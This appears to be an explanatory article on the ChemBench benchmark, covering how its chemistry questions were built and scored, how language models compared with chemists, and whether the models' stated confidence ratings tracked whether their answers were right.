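# Language model and chemist confidence on ChemBench chemistry questions

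## What does ChemBench test, and what would well-judged confidence look like?

ChemBench is a set of 2,788 chemistry questions, with software for testing large language models on them. These models are the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Adrian Mirza, Kevin Jablonka and colleagues built ChemBench to measure how much chemistry the models know and how well they reason with it. In a May 2025 paper in *Nature Chemistry*, they compared leading models of the time with 19 chemists on part of the set, and the best models scored higher than every chemist. They also asked some of the models how sure they were of their answers, but the models' stated confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right.

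### How the benchmark came about

Jablonka leads a junior research group at Friedrich Schiller University Jena, in Germany. His account, *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, starts with ChemNLP, an open-science project he and Michael Pieler launched to train general-purpose chemical models. A model built for one task is easy to grade, but a general-purpose model could be given any task, and they found no suitable benchmark.

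According to *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation*, an independent summary of the journal paper, only 2 of the 204 tasks in BIG-bench, a large general test collection, concerned chemistry, and the LM Eval Harness, another standard suite, had none. Developers often tested whether models could predict the values in tables of molecular properties instead, which covers a narrow part of what chemists do. Earlier chemistry question sets were drawn from university entrance exams or mined automatically from text. Some could not test models that use outside tools or sit behind a commercial interface, while others covered few topics or had not been checked by experts.

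Jablonka thought the work might take weeks, but it took months. After conversations with the chemist Philippe Schwaller, the new group in Jena began collecting and reviewing questions every day, partly as a team-building exercise. But nobody knew whether 20%, 50% or 80% would be a good score, so the team built a website where chemists could answer the same questions.

A preprint on ChemBench came out in 2024 under the title *Are large language models superhuman chemists?*, and Ecosyste.ms' *chembench*, a catalogue entry for the software, still gives it as the work to cite. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* already reported at the preprint stage that the models could not accurately evaluate their own performance. The 2025 journal version replaced the question with a longer title that presents the work as a framework for comparing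 the models' knowledge and reasoning with the expertise of chemists. The research group has since continued developing the software, and LamaLab's *Welcome to ChemBench* describes a package that can now also test models that read images.

### What is in the corpus

The independent summary divides the 2,788 questions by origin. The team produced 1,039 by hand, drawing some from university exams, chemistry olympiads and textbooks and writing others from scratch. It generated the other 1,749 semi-automatically from chemical databases. These ask for facts such as an atom's oxidation state, the number of electrons in a species, a molecule's symmetry class, a substance's acceptable daily intake, or a chemical's required hazard labels. Some ask how many signals a molecule would show in nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) spectroscopy, a technique that reveals structure through the behaviour of atomic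 nuclei in a magnetic field. Database questions make up 63% of the corpus, so a plain average over all 2,788 gives more weight to what they test.

ChemBench has 2,544 multiple-choice questions and 244 open-ended ones. The team labelled each question by difficulty and by the skills it requires (knowledge, reasoning, calculation, intuition, or a mixture). The summary lists two difficulty levels, basic and advanced. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine learning systems in materials science*, a 2025 review by ChemBench team members Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and Jablonka, lists a third level between them.

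Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's collection of model tests, includes a ready-to-run version of *ChemBench* that sorts the questions into nine topics: analytical, general, inorganic, organic, physical and technical chemistry, materials science, toxicity and safety, and "chemical preference". Chemical preference questions show two molecules and ask which one a chemist would rather take forward in an early search for drugs. A comparison of chemistry benchmarks in *ChemExplain* (2026) lists ChemBench's level as undergraduate to graduate.

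Sources give different counts of the questions in ChemBench. The Inspect Evals version has 2,786 because the public copy of the data dropped two duplicates. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2025) gives 2,634, of which 2,441 are multiple-choice. That difference is too large to be explained by two duplicates and may come from a different release of the data, but this is a guess.

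A second, unrelated benchmark is also called ChemBench. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ChemLLM*, gave the name to a set of 4,100 multiple-choice questions on molecules and reactions, which they made at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory to test their own chemistry model. It has nine tasks and the Jena benchmark has nine topics, which makes the two easier to confuse. A reader who sees a "ChemBench score" in another paper has to check the task list. *RLDBF* (2025), for instance, uses the name for a benchmark of name conversion, retrosynthesis, yield prediction and six other tasks. Those are the Shanghai tasks, so its scores don't measure performance on the questions that Mirza and colleagues put to chemists.

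### Molecules as text, hazards as symbols

Language models take text as input, so ChemBench gives them molecules in SMILES, a notation for writing a structure as a single line of characters. Letters stand for atoms, and adjacent atoms share a bond. Hydrogen atoms are usually left out. Parentheses enclose a side branch, an equals sign marks a double bond, and a matching pair of digits joins two atoms to close a ring. Ethanol is `CCO`, acetone is `CC(=O)C`, and benzene is `c1ccccc1`, with lower-case letters for atoms in an aromatic ring. The ChemBench files put markers around each SMILES string so that models with special processing for molecules can recognise it.

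Most chemists do not think in SMILES, and the website showed the volunteers drawings instead. The format can affect how hard a question is. For example, para-xylene in SMILES is `Cc1ccc(C)cc1`. A drawing shows a hexagon with a methyl group at each end, and a chemist can see at a glance that the two methyl groups are equivalent, as are the four hydrogens on the ring. The hydrogen NMR spectrum therefore has two signals. In the string, one methyl group is the first letter and the other is in parentheses near the end, so the reader has to work out the symmetry.

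Many of the safety questions rely on another notation, the Globally Harmonized System (GHS), which is the United Nations' scheme for classifying chemicals and labelling their dangers. Safe Work Australia's *Using the GHS* sets out its nine pictograms. A flame means that a substance is flammable, and a skull and crossbones means that it is toxic or fatal if swallowed, inhaled or touched. A gas cylinder means gas under pressure. The health hazard symbol covers slower or more lasting harm, such as cancer or damage to fertility, and an exclamation mark covers milder toxicity and irritation. Labels also carry standard hazard statements, such as "Toxic if swallowed", and ChemBench has questions on those too.

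Here is an invented question of this kind:

> Which GHS pictograms belong on the label of the substance with the SMILES string `CO`?
>
> A. Flame
> B. Gas cylinder
> C. Skull and crossbones
> D. Corrosion
> E. Health hazard

The string represents methanol, with one carbon and one oxygen joined by a single bond, because SMILES leaves out the hydrogens. Methanol is a flammable, toxic liquid that can damage the optic nerve, so the answer is A, C and E. Someone who mistook the string for the formula of carbon monoxide, a toxic and flammable gas that comes in cylinders, would answer A, B, C and E.

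### How the scoring works

That second answer scores zero because ChemBench counts partly correct answers as wrong. The carbon monoxide answer is correct on four of the five options, but it gets the same score as an answer of D alone.

Other rules would give partial credit. The Hamming loss, for example, is the share of options an answer gets wrong, here one in five, or 0.2. Alampara and colleagues rescored the multiple-choice questions under several such rules. They also changed how they combined the question scores, either weighting questions by difficulty or counting every category equally. The ranking of the models changed as a result. Whether one model beats another on ChemBench therefore depends partly on the scoring rule, at least when the models are close.

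Strict scoring also affects the study of confidence, because each answer must be marked right or wrong before anyone can judge whether confidence fits the answers. A confident answer with one pictogram too many counts as confidently wrong, just as a completely wrong one does. A more lenient rule would reduce some of the measured overconfidence.

Before scoring, the software has to find the answer in what the model wrote. It searches the text for set patterns, converts number words into digits, and passes the text to another language model if the patterns fail. The team had a lot of trouble with Roman numerals and scientific notation. The software also detects and reports refusals to answer. Because it needs only the finished text, the same test works for a model on its own or one that searches the literature before answering.

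Running all 2,788 questions on many models costs money, and few volunteers would answer them all. According to the summary, a single evaluation on HELM, another large test suite, costs more than US$10,000. For routine use, the team therefore made ChemBench-Mini, a subset of 236 questions balanced across topics and skills, and used it to compare models with chemists.

Alampara and colleagues say that they built the first version of ChemBench by gathering diverse questions from sources such as university exams, and that this makes it hard to tell which skills the benchmark measures. Researchers can use it to compare models, but the comparison does not necessarily reveal anything deeper about them. This limits what the accuracy results show. It is less of a problem for the confidence results, because researchers can ask a model how sure it is about any question with a known answer, whatever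 skill the question requires.

### What well-judged confidence means

Accuracy describes a whole set of answers, but a person with one answer to a chemistry question needs a reason to trust that answer or look it up. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) illustrates this with two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence tracks its correctness, users can spot its likely errors by their low confidence, but they can't tell the other model's errors from its correct answers.

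There are several ways to judge a language model's confidence. The model produces text piece by piece and assigns a probability to each piece, so one can look at those probabilities. One can also look at its behaviour, such as hedging or declining to answer, or ask it how sure it is. These signals can disagree, and a model with sensible internal probabilities may still give poor estimates of its confidence when asked. The ChemBench team asked the models, because many commercial models do not reveal their internal probabilities and users see only the text.

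Stated confidence can be good or bad in more than one way. It shows good calibration if it agrees with how often the answers are right. Of the answers that a model gives at 80%, 80% should be right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, define overconfidence as average confidence minus accuracy over a set of questions:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

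A negative result means underconfidence. Errors in opposite directions cancel out in this measure. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 80% on five questions and 40% on five others, and it gets three right in each group. Its average confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its overconfidence is zero, even though its confidence was 20 points too high in the first group and 20 points too low in the second.

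Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the cancelling. It sorts the N answers into M bins by stated confidence, say 0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on. In each bin it takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps, with more weight for fuller bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here |B_m| is the number of answers in bin m. The model in the last paragraph has an ECE of 0.20. ECE depends on where the bins begin and end, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense complain that researchers seldom justify this choice.

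The Brier score needs no bins. It takes the confidence p for each answer, subtracts 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, squares the difference, and averages:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower scores are better. A confident right answer scores close to 0, and a confident wrong one scores close to 1. A model gets its best average score by stating the true chance that its answer is right, so overstating or understating that chance makes the average worse.

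### A worked example

Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with a stated confidence of 90%, and gets six right. Its overconfidence is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. All ten answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is also 0.30. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong answer adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.33.

If the model instead states 60% each time and gets the same six right, overconfidence and ECE both fall to zero, and the Brier score falls to (6 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.24. This is perfect calibration on paper, but it is nearly useless to someone judging a single answer, because the four wrong answers have the same 60% confidence as the six right ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same case to show that calibration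 does not guarantee discrimination, meaning higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones.

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help to tell right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

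The table adds two more ways in which the same model could have stated its confidence, again with six of ten right.

| Stated confidence | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% on all ten | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five (four right), 40% on five (two right) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 90% on the six right, 10% on the four wrong | −0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.00 |

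The third row shows what well-judged confidence might look like. The stated confidence matches how often the answers are correct, and it gives some indication of which answers to check. The last row is by far the most useful of the four, yet it ranks only third on ECE, behind the model that gave 60% every time.

The Brier score ranks the rows correctly because it reflects both calibration and discrimination. When answers are grouped by stated confidence, one part of the score depends only on overall accuracy. With six of ten right, that part is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Miscalibration adds to it, and discrimination subtracts from it. In the first row, confidence and accuracy differ by 0.30, and adding the square of that gap, 0.09, gives 0.33. In the third row, each group's accuracy differs from the overall 60% by 0.20, and subtracting the square of that difference, 0.04, gives 0.20.

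There is some disagreement over which quality matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense find the AUROC less useful in deployment because it depends only on the order of the confidences. Adding the same amount to every confidence leaves the AUROC unchanged, however inflated the numbers become. This matters if a user or another program acts on the number itself, but a constant exaggeration is fairly easy to correct once someone has noticed it. If a model gives the same confidence to right and wrong answers, no correction of the numbers will separate them, so they can't help a chemist decide which answers to look up.

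ChemBench collected confidence as a rating from 1 to 5 rather than a percentage, and it didn't define what probability each rating represents. A 4 could mean 80%, as four fifths of the maximum, or 75%, as three quarters of the way from 1 to 5. A model that rated every answer 4 and got 60% right would have an overconfidence of 0.20 on the first reading and 0.15 on the second. The readings differ more at the bottom of the scale, where a 1 means either 20% or 0%. ECE and the Brier score also depend on which reading is used. Discrimination can be measured directly from the ratings, because it depends only on whether right answers received higher ratings than wrong ones.

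## Where did the models beat the chemists, and where did they fail?

On the 236 questions of ChemBench-Mini, the leading model, o1-preview, got almost twice as many right as the best of the 19 chemists. OpenAI released it in September 2024 and had trained it to work through problems in writing before answering. *A Benchmark Resource for Chemistry-Focused LLM Evaluation* reports that many other models beat the average chemist. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which Meta lets anyone download, came close to the best closed models. All of these models came out in 2024 or earlier, and the labs have replaced them several times since, so the scores describe only that generation.

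In *Behind the ChemBench Paper*, Jablonka draws two lessons from the models' lead over the chemists. He would try hard to recruit a student who did twice as well as the others on exams, so he suggests that chemists should perhaps be as eager to work with these models. He also thinks teachers need to reconsider what they are testing if models do so well on students' exams. The first lesson assumes that a high score is the sign of a good chemist, but the results by topic mostly support his doubts about what exams test.

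### How large was the lead?

The percentages behind the factor of two are hard to determine. LamaLab's *ChemBenchmark* is an early leaderboard from Jablonka's group. TakeoverBench's *Chemical weapons development*, a web page that tracks AI capabilities relevant to such weapons, copies scores from a later leaderboard. Neither specifies which set of questions its scores are based on.

| Model | Early leaderboard | Later leaderboard |
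|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | not listed | 64% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 61% |
| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | not listed | 58% |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 36% | 52% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 41% |

If the 64% for o1-preview refers to ChemBench-Mini, the best chemist got roughly a third of the questions right. The scores in the two columns differ by more than the gaps between the top models. GPT-4 ranked second on the early leaderboard but below its predecessor, GPT-3.5 Turbo, on the later one. The other models on both leaderboards gained between 13 and 21 points. Changes to the questions or to how the software parsed the answers could explain these differences.

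The later leaderboard also lists DeepSeek R1, a strong reasoning model, at 1%, probably because the scoring software failed to read its answers. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* found that R1 often did not format its answers as instructed, and that using more tolerant software to read them raised its score on another chemistry test from 24% to 50%.

Accuracy rose with model size, measured in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On the later leaderboard, Llama 3.1 scored 47% with 8 billion parameters, 53% with 70 billion and 58% with 405 billion. But Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 46%, well above the 27% of the older Llama 2 with 70 billion.

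### Strong and weak topics

The models did well on general chemistry and on technical chemistry, which deals with industrial processes. They did poorly on analytical chemistry, which deals with identifying and measuring substances, and on toxicity and safety.

A model can get most questions on a topic wrong and still outperform the chemists if they get even more wrong. Chemistry World reported that models outperformed chemists in every topic area in the 2024 preprint. The comparison with chemists is useful to someone choosing between asking a model and asking a colleague, but someone about to act on a model's answer needs to know how often such answers are right.

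Models did better on textbook-style questions than on those the team generated from databases. Both weak topics include database questions. Those in toxicity and safety cover hazard labels and acceptable daily intakes, and those in analytical chemistry cover the number of NMR signals. The low scores in these topics may be due as much to how the team made the questions as to the subject.

### Counting NMR signals

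One of the hardest tasks was predicting how many signals a molecule shows in its NMR spectrum. Even o1-preview got only 22% of these questions right.

In hydrogen NMR, each signal marks a radio frequency that hydrogen nuclei absorb, and the frequency depends on the atoms around each nucleus. Hydrogens that are interchangeable by the molecule's symmetry have the same surroundings, so they share a signal. Answering the question therefore means counting the different kinds of hydrogen in the molecule.

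Here is para-xylene again, with three other molecules that have the same formula, C₈H₁₀. Each has a benzene ring and ten hydrogens.

| Molecule | SMILES | Hydrogen signals |
|---|---|---|
| para-xylene | `Cc1ccc(C)cc1` | 2 |
| ortho-xylene | `Cc1ccccc1C` | 3 |
| meta-xylene | `Cc1cccc(C)c1` | 4 |
| ethylbenzene | `CCc1ccccc1` | 5 |

The three xylenes differ only in where the second methyl group sits on the ring. In meta-xylene, a mirror line runs through the ring midway between the two methyl groups. The methyl groups mirror each other, so they share one signal. Two of the ring hydrogens also mirror each other and share another. The other two ring hydrogens lie on the line, one at each end, and each gives its own signal, for a total of four.

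To get these answers from the string, a model has to close the ring, place the methyl groups on it, and work out which atoms could swap places without changing the molecule. Counting letters will not work, because each xylene has six carbons that carry hydrogen, and a model that gave each of them its own signal would always answer six. The chemists could look for the symmetry in a drawing.

A drawing might not have helped the models much. The Jena group later built MaCBench, a benchmark for models that read images. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (Alampara, Schilling-Wilhelmi and colleagues, 2024) reports that these models matched hand-drawn molecules to their SMILES strings 80% of the time. But they correctly named the relationship between two isomers (molecules with the same atoms in a different arrangement) only 24% of the time,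 against 14% for guessing. Whenever the team gave the same information as both text and an image, the models did better with the text.

Some models of 2024 could barely read SMILES strings. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, GPT-4o correctly counted the carbon atoms in a string in 4% of cases, although counting carbons doesn't require recognizing symmetry. GPT-4o has 61% on the later ChemBench leaderboard, so a model could get a respectable overall score while hardly being able to read a structure. Later models still have this problem. *ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested ten of them and traced 82% of the variation in their scores to questions that require an answer in SMILES. Human experts scored 36.3% on that test, and the best of the ten models scored 27.8%.

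### An exam on chemical law

The chemists did worst on questions from an exam that the models could pass, which tests knowledge of Germany's Chemical Prohibition Ordinance. The ordinance restricts the sale of dangerous chemicals, and people must pass the exam to sell some of them. On a sample of the questions, GPT-4 scored 71%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 61%, and the chemists 3%.

A score of 3% is surprisingly low even for people who know nothing about the subject. Random guessing would score 25% on questions with four options and one right answer. It would score about 3% on questions with five options where one or more can be right, because there are 31 possible answers. So the chemists' score probably reflects ChemBench's strict rule on partly correct answers as well as their ignorance of the law.

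Still, the models faced the same questions and did far better, most likely because they had read more about the subject. The text of a law is public, and licensing exams often have commentary and practice material, but a research chemist can work for years without learning the rules for selling chemicals. The exam mostly tests whether someone has studied those rules, so it is a poor measure of who is better at chemistry. A chemist who needed the certificate would study for it.

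GPT-4 also beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet here by ten points, although Claude ranked higher on both leaderboards. Knowledge of this ordinance seems partly separate from what the overall score measures.

### Facts that literature search did not find

The models also struggled with questions that a chemist would answer by looking up a fact in a specialised database, such as PubChem, a public collection of data on chemical substances, or Gestis, a German database on hazardous substances. A model without tools can only recall such facts from its training.

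Mirza and colleagues also tested PaperQA2, an agent (a language model that can use tools over several steps) that answers questions from scientific papers. *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. PaperQA2 turns the question into a keyword search, cuts the papers it finds into passages, and ranks the passages by how closely they match the question. A language model then summarises the top passages and scores their relevance. The agent can search again or follow citations to further papers before it writes an answer from the best summaries.

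This works well when the answer is in a paper. Skarlinski and colleagues wrote 248 multiple-choice questions whose answers appear in the body of a paper but not in its abstract. PaperQA2 got 66.0% of them right. It declined to answer about a fifth for lack of information and got 85.2% of the rest right. Human annotators who had or were working towards a doctorate in biology or a related field got 67.7% right overall and 73.8% of those they answered. They had about a week and full internet access, and were paid for good performance.

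On ChemBench, letting models search the literature did not make up for the facts they lacked. The study team thinks this is because papers are the wrong source for those facts. A chemist who uses a solvent in a synthesis has little reason to list its hazard statements in the paper, and a regulator's figure for acceptable daily intake may be in a database that a paper search doesn't cover.

The explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not separate it from other causes. Körner reports in *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*, a University of Jena press release, that neither of the two tool-using agents the team tested matched the best models. An agent depends on the language model inside it as well as on its sources. Skarlinski and colleagues found that their agent was less accurate with summaries written by weaker models than with no summaries. An agent built on an older model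 could therefore do worse than o1-preview even with access to the right database. A cleaner test would ask one model the same questions on its own, with papers, and with access to PubChem and Gestis.

### Choosing between two molecules

The chemical preference questions test the intuition that medicinal chemists develop over years about which molecules tend to work as drugs. When choosing between two molecules, models often did no better than chance, including some that did very well on other parts of the benchmark.

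The pairs come from *Extracting medicinal chemistry intuition via preference machine learning* (2023). Choung, Vianello and colleagues showed pairs of molecules to 35 chemists at the drug company Novartis and collected more than 5,000 choices over several months. ChemBench uses a sample of 1,000 pairs and counts an answer as right if it matches the chemist's choice.

Matching that choice every time is impossible, because chemists disagree. Choung and colleagues measured agreement with a statistic called kappa, which compares the observed agreement p_o with the agreement p_e that chance alone would produce:

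$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In two preliminary rounds it was 0.40 and 0.32. If chance agreement on a choice between two molecules is 50%, two chemists agreed on about 70% and 66% of pairs in those rounds. When chemists saw a pair a second time, they repeated their earlier choice 79% to 100% of the time, depending on the chemist and the round.

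So a model with the judgement of a typical Novartis chemist might score around 70%, and it is fair to compare that figure with 50%. The chemists' choices followed a pattern that a small neural network could partly learn. Choung and colleagues trained one on the choices, and its AUROC for predicting the preferred molecule rose from 0.60 with 1,000 pairs to above 0.74 with 5,000, and was still rising when the data ran out. The network gave lower scores to long carbon chains and favoured ring systems common in existing drugs. Its scores correlated only weakly with standard formulas for drug-likeness, so the chemists were not just applying a known rule.

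Two things count in the language models' favour. The small network was trained on thousands of choices by the same chemists, while the language models had to predict those chemists' preferences without seeing their earlier choices, and some of those preferences may be particular to Novartis. The later pairs may also be unusually hard, because the team used active learning, which typically selects the examples a network can learn most from. Those tend to be close calls, and the agreement figures come from the earlier rounds.

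Preference questions also affect the overall scores. With 1,000 pairs, they would make up 36% of the full corpus, and a model guessing at random would gain about 18 percentage points from them. If o1-preview's 64% score covers the full corpus and the model performed at chance on these pairs, it answered about 72% of the other questions correctly. Preference questions should affect scores less in ChemBench-Mini, which balances its topics.

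### Did the models rely on what they had seen before?

Mirza and colleagues also found no correlation between the complexity of a molecule and how well the models answered questions about it. They inferred that the models may be relying on how close a question is to their training data rather than reasoning about the molecule's structure.

A model that works out answers from a molecule's structure should make more mistakes on large, branched molecules than on small ones, because there are more details to track. Recall requires only that the molecule appeared in the training text, and a complicated molecule can be famous. If accuracy does not fall as molecules become more complex, recall therefore seems more likely. The gap between textbook and database questions also fits recall, since textbook material is common in training text.

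But a missing correlation is weak evidence by itself. Some answers, such as an acceptable daily intake, cannot be worked out from a molecule's structure, so complexity should make no difference to them. On NMR questions, a bigger molecule can be easier. Hexamethylbenzene has twelve carbons but only one signal, because all its hydrogens are equivalent, while propan-1-ol (`CCCO`) has three carbons and four signals. A model that gets 22% right across simple and complex molecules also has little room to do worse on the complex ones. Finally, the analysis did not measure familiarity, which the inference is about.

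Alampara and colleagues tested more directly whether models do better on material that is common in their training data. They used the number of Google results for a crystal structure's name to estimate how often it appears in training data, and compared these counts with the answers of four image-reading models. In all four tasks, the structures that the models got right had more search results. This was true even when the task was to count the different elements in a picture, which should require no prior knowledge. This is the best direct support for the inference that familiarity helps, but it concerns images of crystals, and well-known crystals such as table salt may also have simpler structures.

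Another approach is to rewrite the question without changing the molecule. Ethanol can be written as `CCO`, `OCC` or `C(O)C`. Chemistry software usually uses one standard string per molecule, called canonical SMILES, but a model that had read the structure would do equally well with any of them. In *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, OpenAI's o3-mini had to find the shortest path between two atoms. At its highest setting, it was right 89% of the time with canonical strings, and performance dropped by about 40% with shuffled ones. The drop may not be due to memory, because the canonical strings always began at one of the two atoms, so the model could often read the distance off the position of the other. Shuffling made little difference when the model had to turn strings into systematic chemical names.

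*MolecularIQ* (Bartmann, Schimunek and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate recall from reasoning. Software computes every answer from the molecule's structure, so models are unlikely to have seen the answers in training. Of the 38 downloadable models tested on its 5,111 questions, the ten best all did worse when the strings representing molecules were shuffled, or when benzene rings were written with alternating double bonds instead of lower-case letters. This suggests that they depended on familiar ways of writing molecules. Accuracy on counting questions also fell as molecules became more complex, as one would expect of a model that works through a structure. ChemBench results did not show this pattern.

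Most of their counting questions are paired with a question that asks where the counted features are. A model that has learned that similar-looking molecules usually have two rings can get the count right, but it won't be able to identify which atoms form the rings. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B at its highest reasoning setting, scored 46.8% on counting and 42.5% on locating, so most of its correct counts probably came from finding the features. Llama-3.3 70B, a model from late 2024 that does not reason at length before answering, scored 11.1% on counting and 1.9% on locating. Part of that gap may come from trouble numbering the atoms, which only the locating questions require.

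The inference therefore looks sounder for the ordinary chat models of 2024, which were most of the models tested on ChemBench, than for later models trained to reason. It is harder to judge for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, because Bartmann and colleagues did not test it.

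## Did the models' stated confidence track whether they were right?

A chemist would like to know when a model is guessing, so Mirza and colleagues asked some of the top models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could answer a question correctly. Some models' ratings had no meaningful relation to whether their answers were right. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings tracked correctness better on average but were still misleading on some topics, such as hazard pictograms.

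### How the test worked

Each model answered the questions and rated its confidence that it could answer each one correctly. Software marked the answers right or wrong, and the team compared the marks with the ratings. If the ratings tracked accuracy, a model should have answered a larger share of questions correctly among those it rated 5 than among those it rated 4, and so on down the scale.

Hu, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hydro-Science and Engineering Knowledge of Large Language Models*, used almost the same method as ChemBench on 4,000 questions about water engineering, and they cite the ChemBench paper for one of their reasons. They gave the model a question and the answer it had chosen, and asked it to return only a whole number from 1 (lowest confidence) to 5 (highest). They then grouped the questions by rating and calculated the accuracy in each group. The main difference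 from ChemBench is that their models rated an answer they had already given.

### Why the team did not use token probabilities

A model's internal probabilities apply to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To get a single figure for a whole answer y to a question x, researchers multiply the probabilities of its T tokens, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense explain:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

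Multiplying token probabilities tends to give long answers low scores. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.9 scores 0.9, but an answer with five tokens at 0.9 each scores 0.59. Researchers often correct for length by taking the T-th root of the product, where T is the number of tokens, which brings the second score back to 0.9.

ChemBench could not rely on token probabilities because many commercial systems did not provide them, and many newer ones still don't. *LLMbench* (2026) reports that Anthropic's public interface did not give them for Claude models. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes an error message indicating that they are unavailable for reasoning models, although GPT-5.1 did return some.

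Even when the probabilities are available, they can mislead. A model may put all its probability on methanol but split it between the names "methanol", "methyl alcohol" and "wood alcohol". Each name then gets a fairly low probability only because the substance has several names. A confidence rating from 1 to 5 applies to the meaning of the answer, regardless of its wording.

Tools make the probabilities even harder to interpret. Suppose an agent looks up the acceptable daily intake of a food additive and finds a passage that gives 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The model can copy that figure into its answer with a probability close to 1, even if the passage is about a different additive. The probabilities of the final tokens do not reflect whether the agent chose the right passage.

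Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question many times and count how often its answers agree. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) rules this out for agents because the computation required grows with both the number of repeats and the number of steps in each run. Ten repeats of the full ChemBench set would require 27,880 answers per model.

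Asking models to rate their confidence was the practical choice, but it tests only what they write. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, trained simple classifiers to predict whether five downloadable models' answers were right from the models' internal activity. The classifiers separated right answers from wrong ones better than the models' own statements did, by 0.05 to 0.15 in AUROC. A poor result on ChemBench therefore shows only that asking for a rating did not produce a usable sign of a model's errors. The model's internal activity may still contain one.

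### Reading accuracy against ratings

A plot of the results usually puts the rating on the horizontal axis and the share of right answers on the vertical axis, often with bars showing how many answers got each rating. Here are invented results for two models that each answered 100 questions and gave the same ratings.

| Rating | Answers | Model A: right | Model B: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 (60%) | 1 (20%) |
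| 2 | 10 | 6 (60%) | 3 (30%) |
| 3 | 20 | 12 (60%) | 9 (45%) |
| 4 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 26 (65%) |
| 5 | 25 | 15 (60%) | 21 (84%) |
| All | 100 | 60 (60%) | 60 (60%) |

Model A's line is flat, while model B's rises. Both models have an accuracy of 60% and an average rating of 3.7, so the difference doesn't show in those averages. It does show in their AUROCs, which are 0.50 for model A and 0.72 for model B.

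Suppose a chemist checks the 35 of 100 answers that a model rated 3 or lower. With model B, this catches 22 of the 40 errors. With model A, it catches 14, the number expected from checking 35 answers at random. The finding of no meaningful relation between confidence and correctness on ChemBench describes models like A.

The bars matter as much as the line because points based on few answers are imprecise. If the true accuracy is 60%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points for a point based on 40 answers and about 22 for a point based on 5. A dip or peak at a rating that a model rarely uses may therefore be noise.

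Accuracy can also rise steeply with stated confidence even when most errors have the top rating. GLM-4-32B, one of the two models that Hu and colleagues tested, was right on 74.4% of the answers it rated 5 and only 34.8% of those it rated 4. That drop is a good reason to check the answers rated 4. But the model rated 81.4% of its answers 5, and its overall accuracy was 67.9%, so about two thirds of its errors must have been rated 5.

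Körner reports something similar for ChemBench: the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence, particularly when predicting NMR spectra. Confident errors alone do not show that accuracy failed to rise with stated confidence. A model that rates nearly every answer 5 will make many confident errors on topics where its accuracy is low. If a model had o1-preview's 22% accuracy on counting NMR signals and rated all of those answers 5, it would be wrong on 78% of them, but its ratings could still be informative on other topics.

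The reverse can also happen, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's better average should be interpreted with care. Suppose a model rates every general chemistry answer 5 and every NMR answer 3, and gets 80% of the first and 20% of the second right. The plot for all questions together would rise steeply, but only because the model is worse at NMR, which a chemist could learn once. The ratings wouldn't help the chemist pick out the NMR answers that are right.

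### Why a line might be flat

ChemBench questions vary widely in difficulty. For example, o1-preview did far worse on the NMR questions than on the rest. So uniform difficulty, which would produce a flat line even for a model with excellent judgement, does not explain much here.

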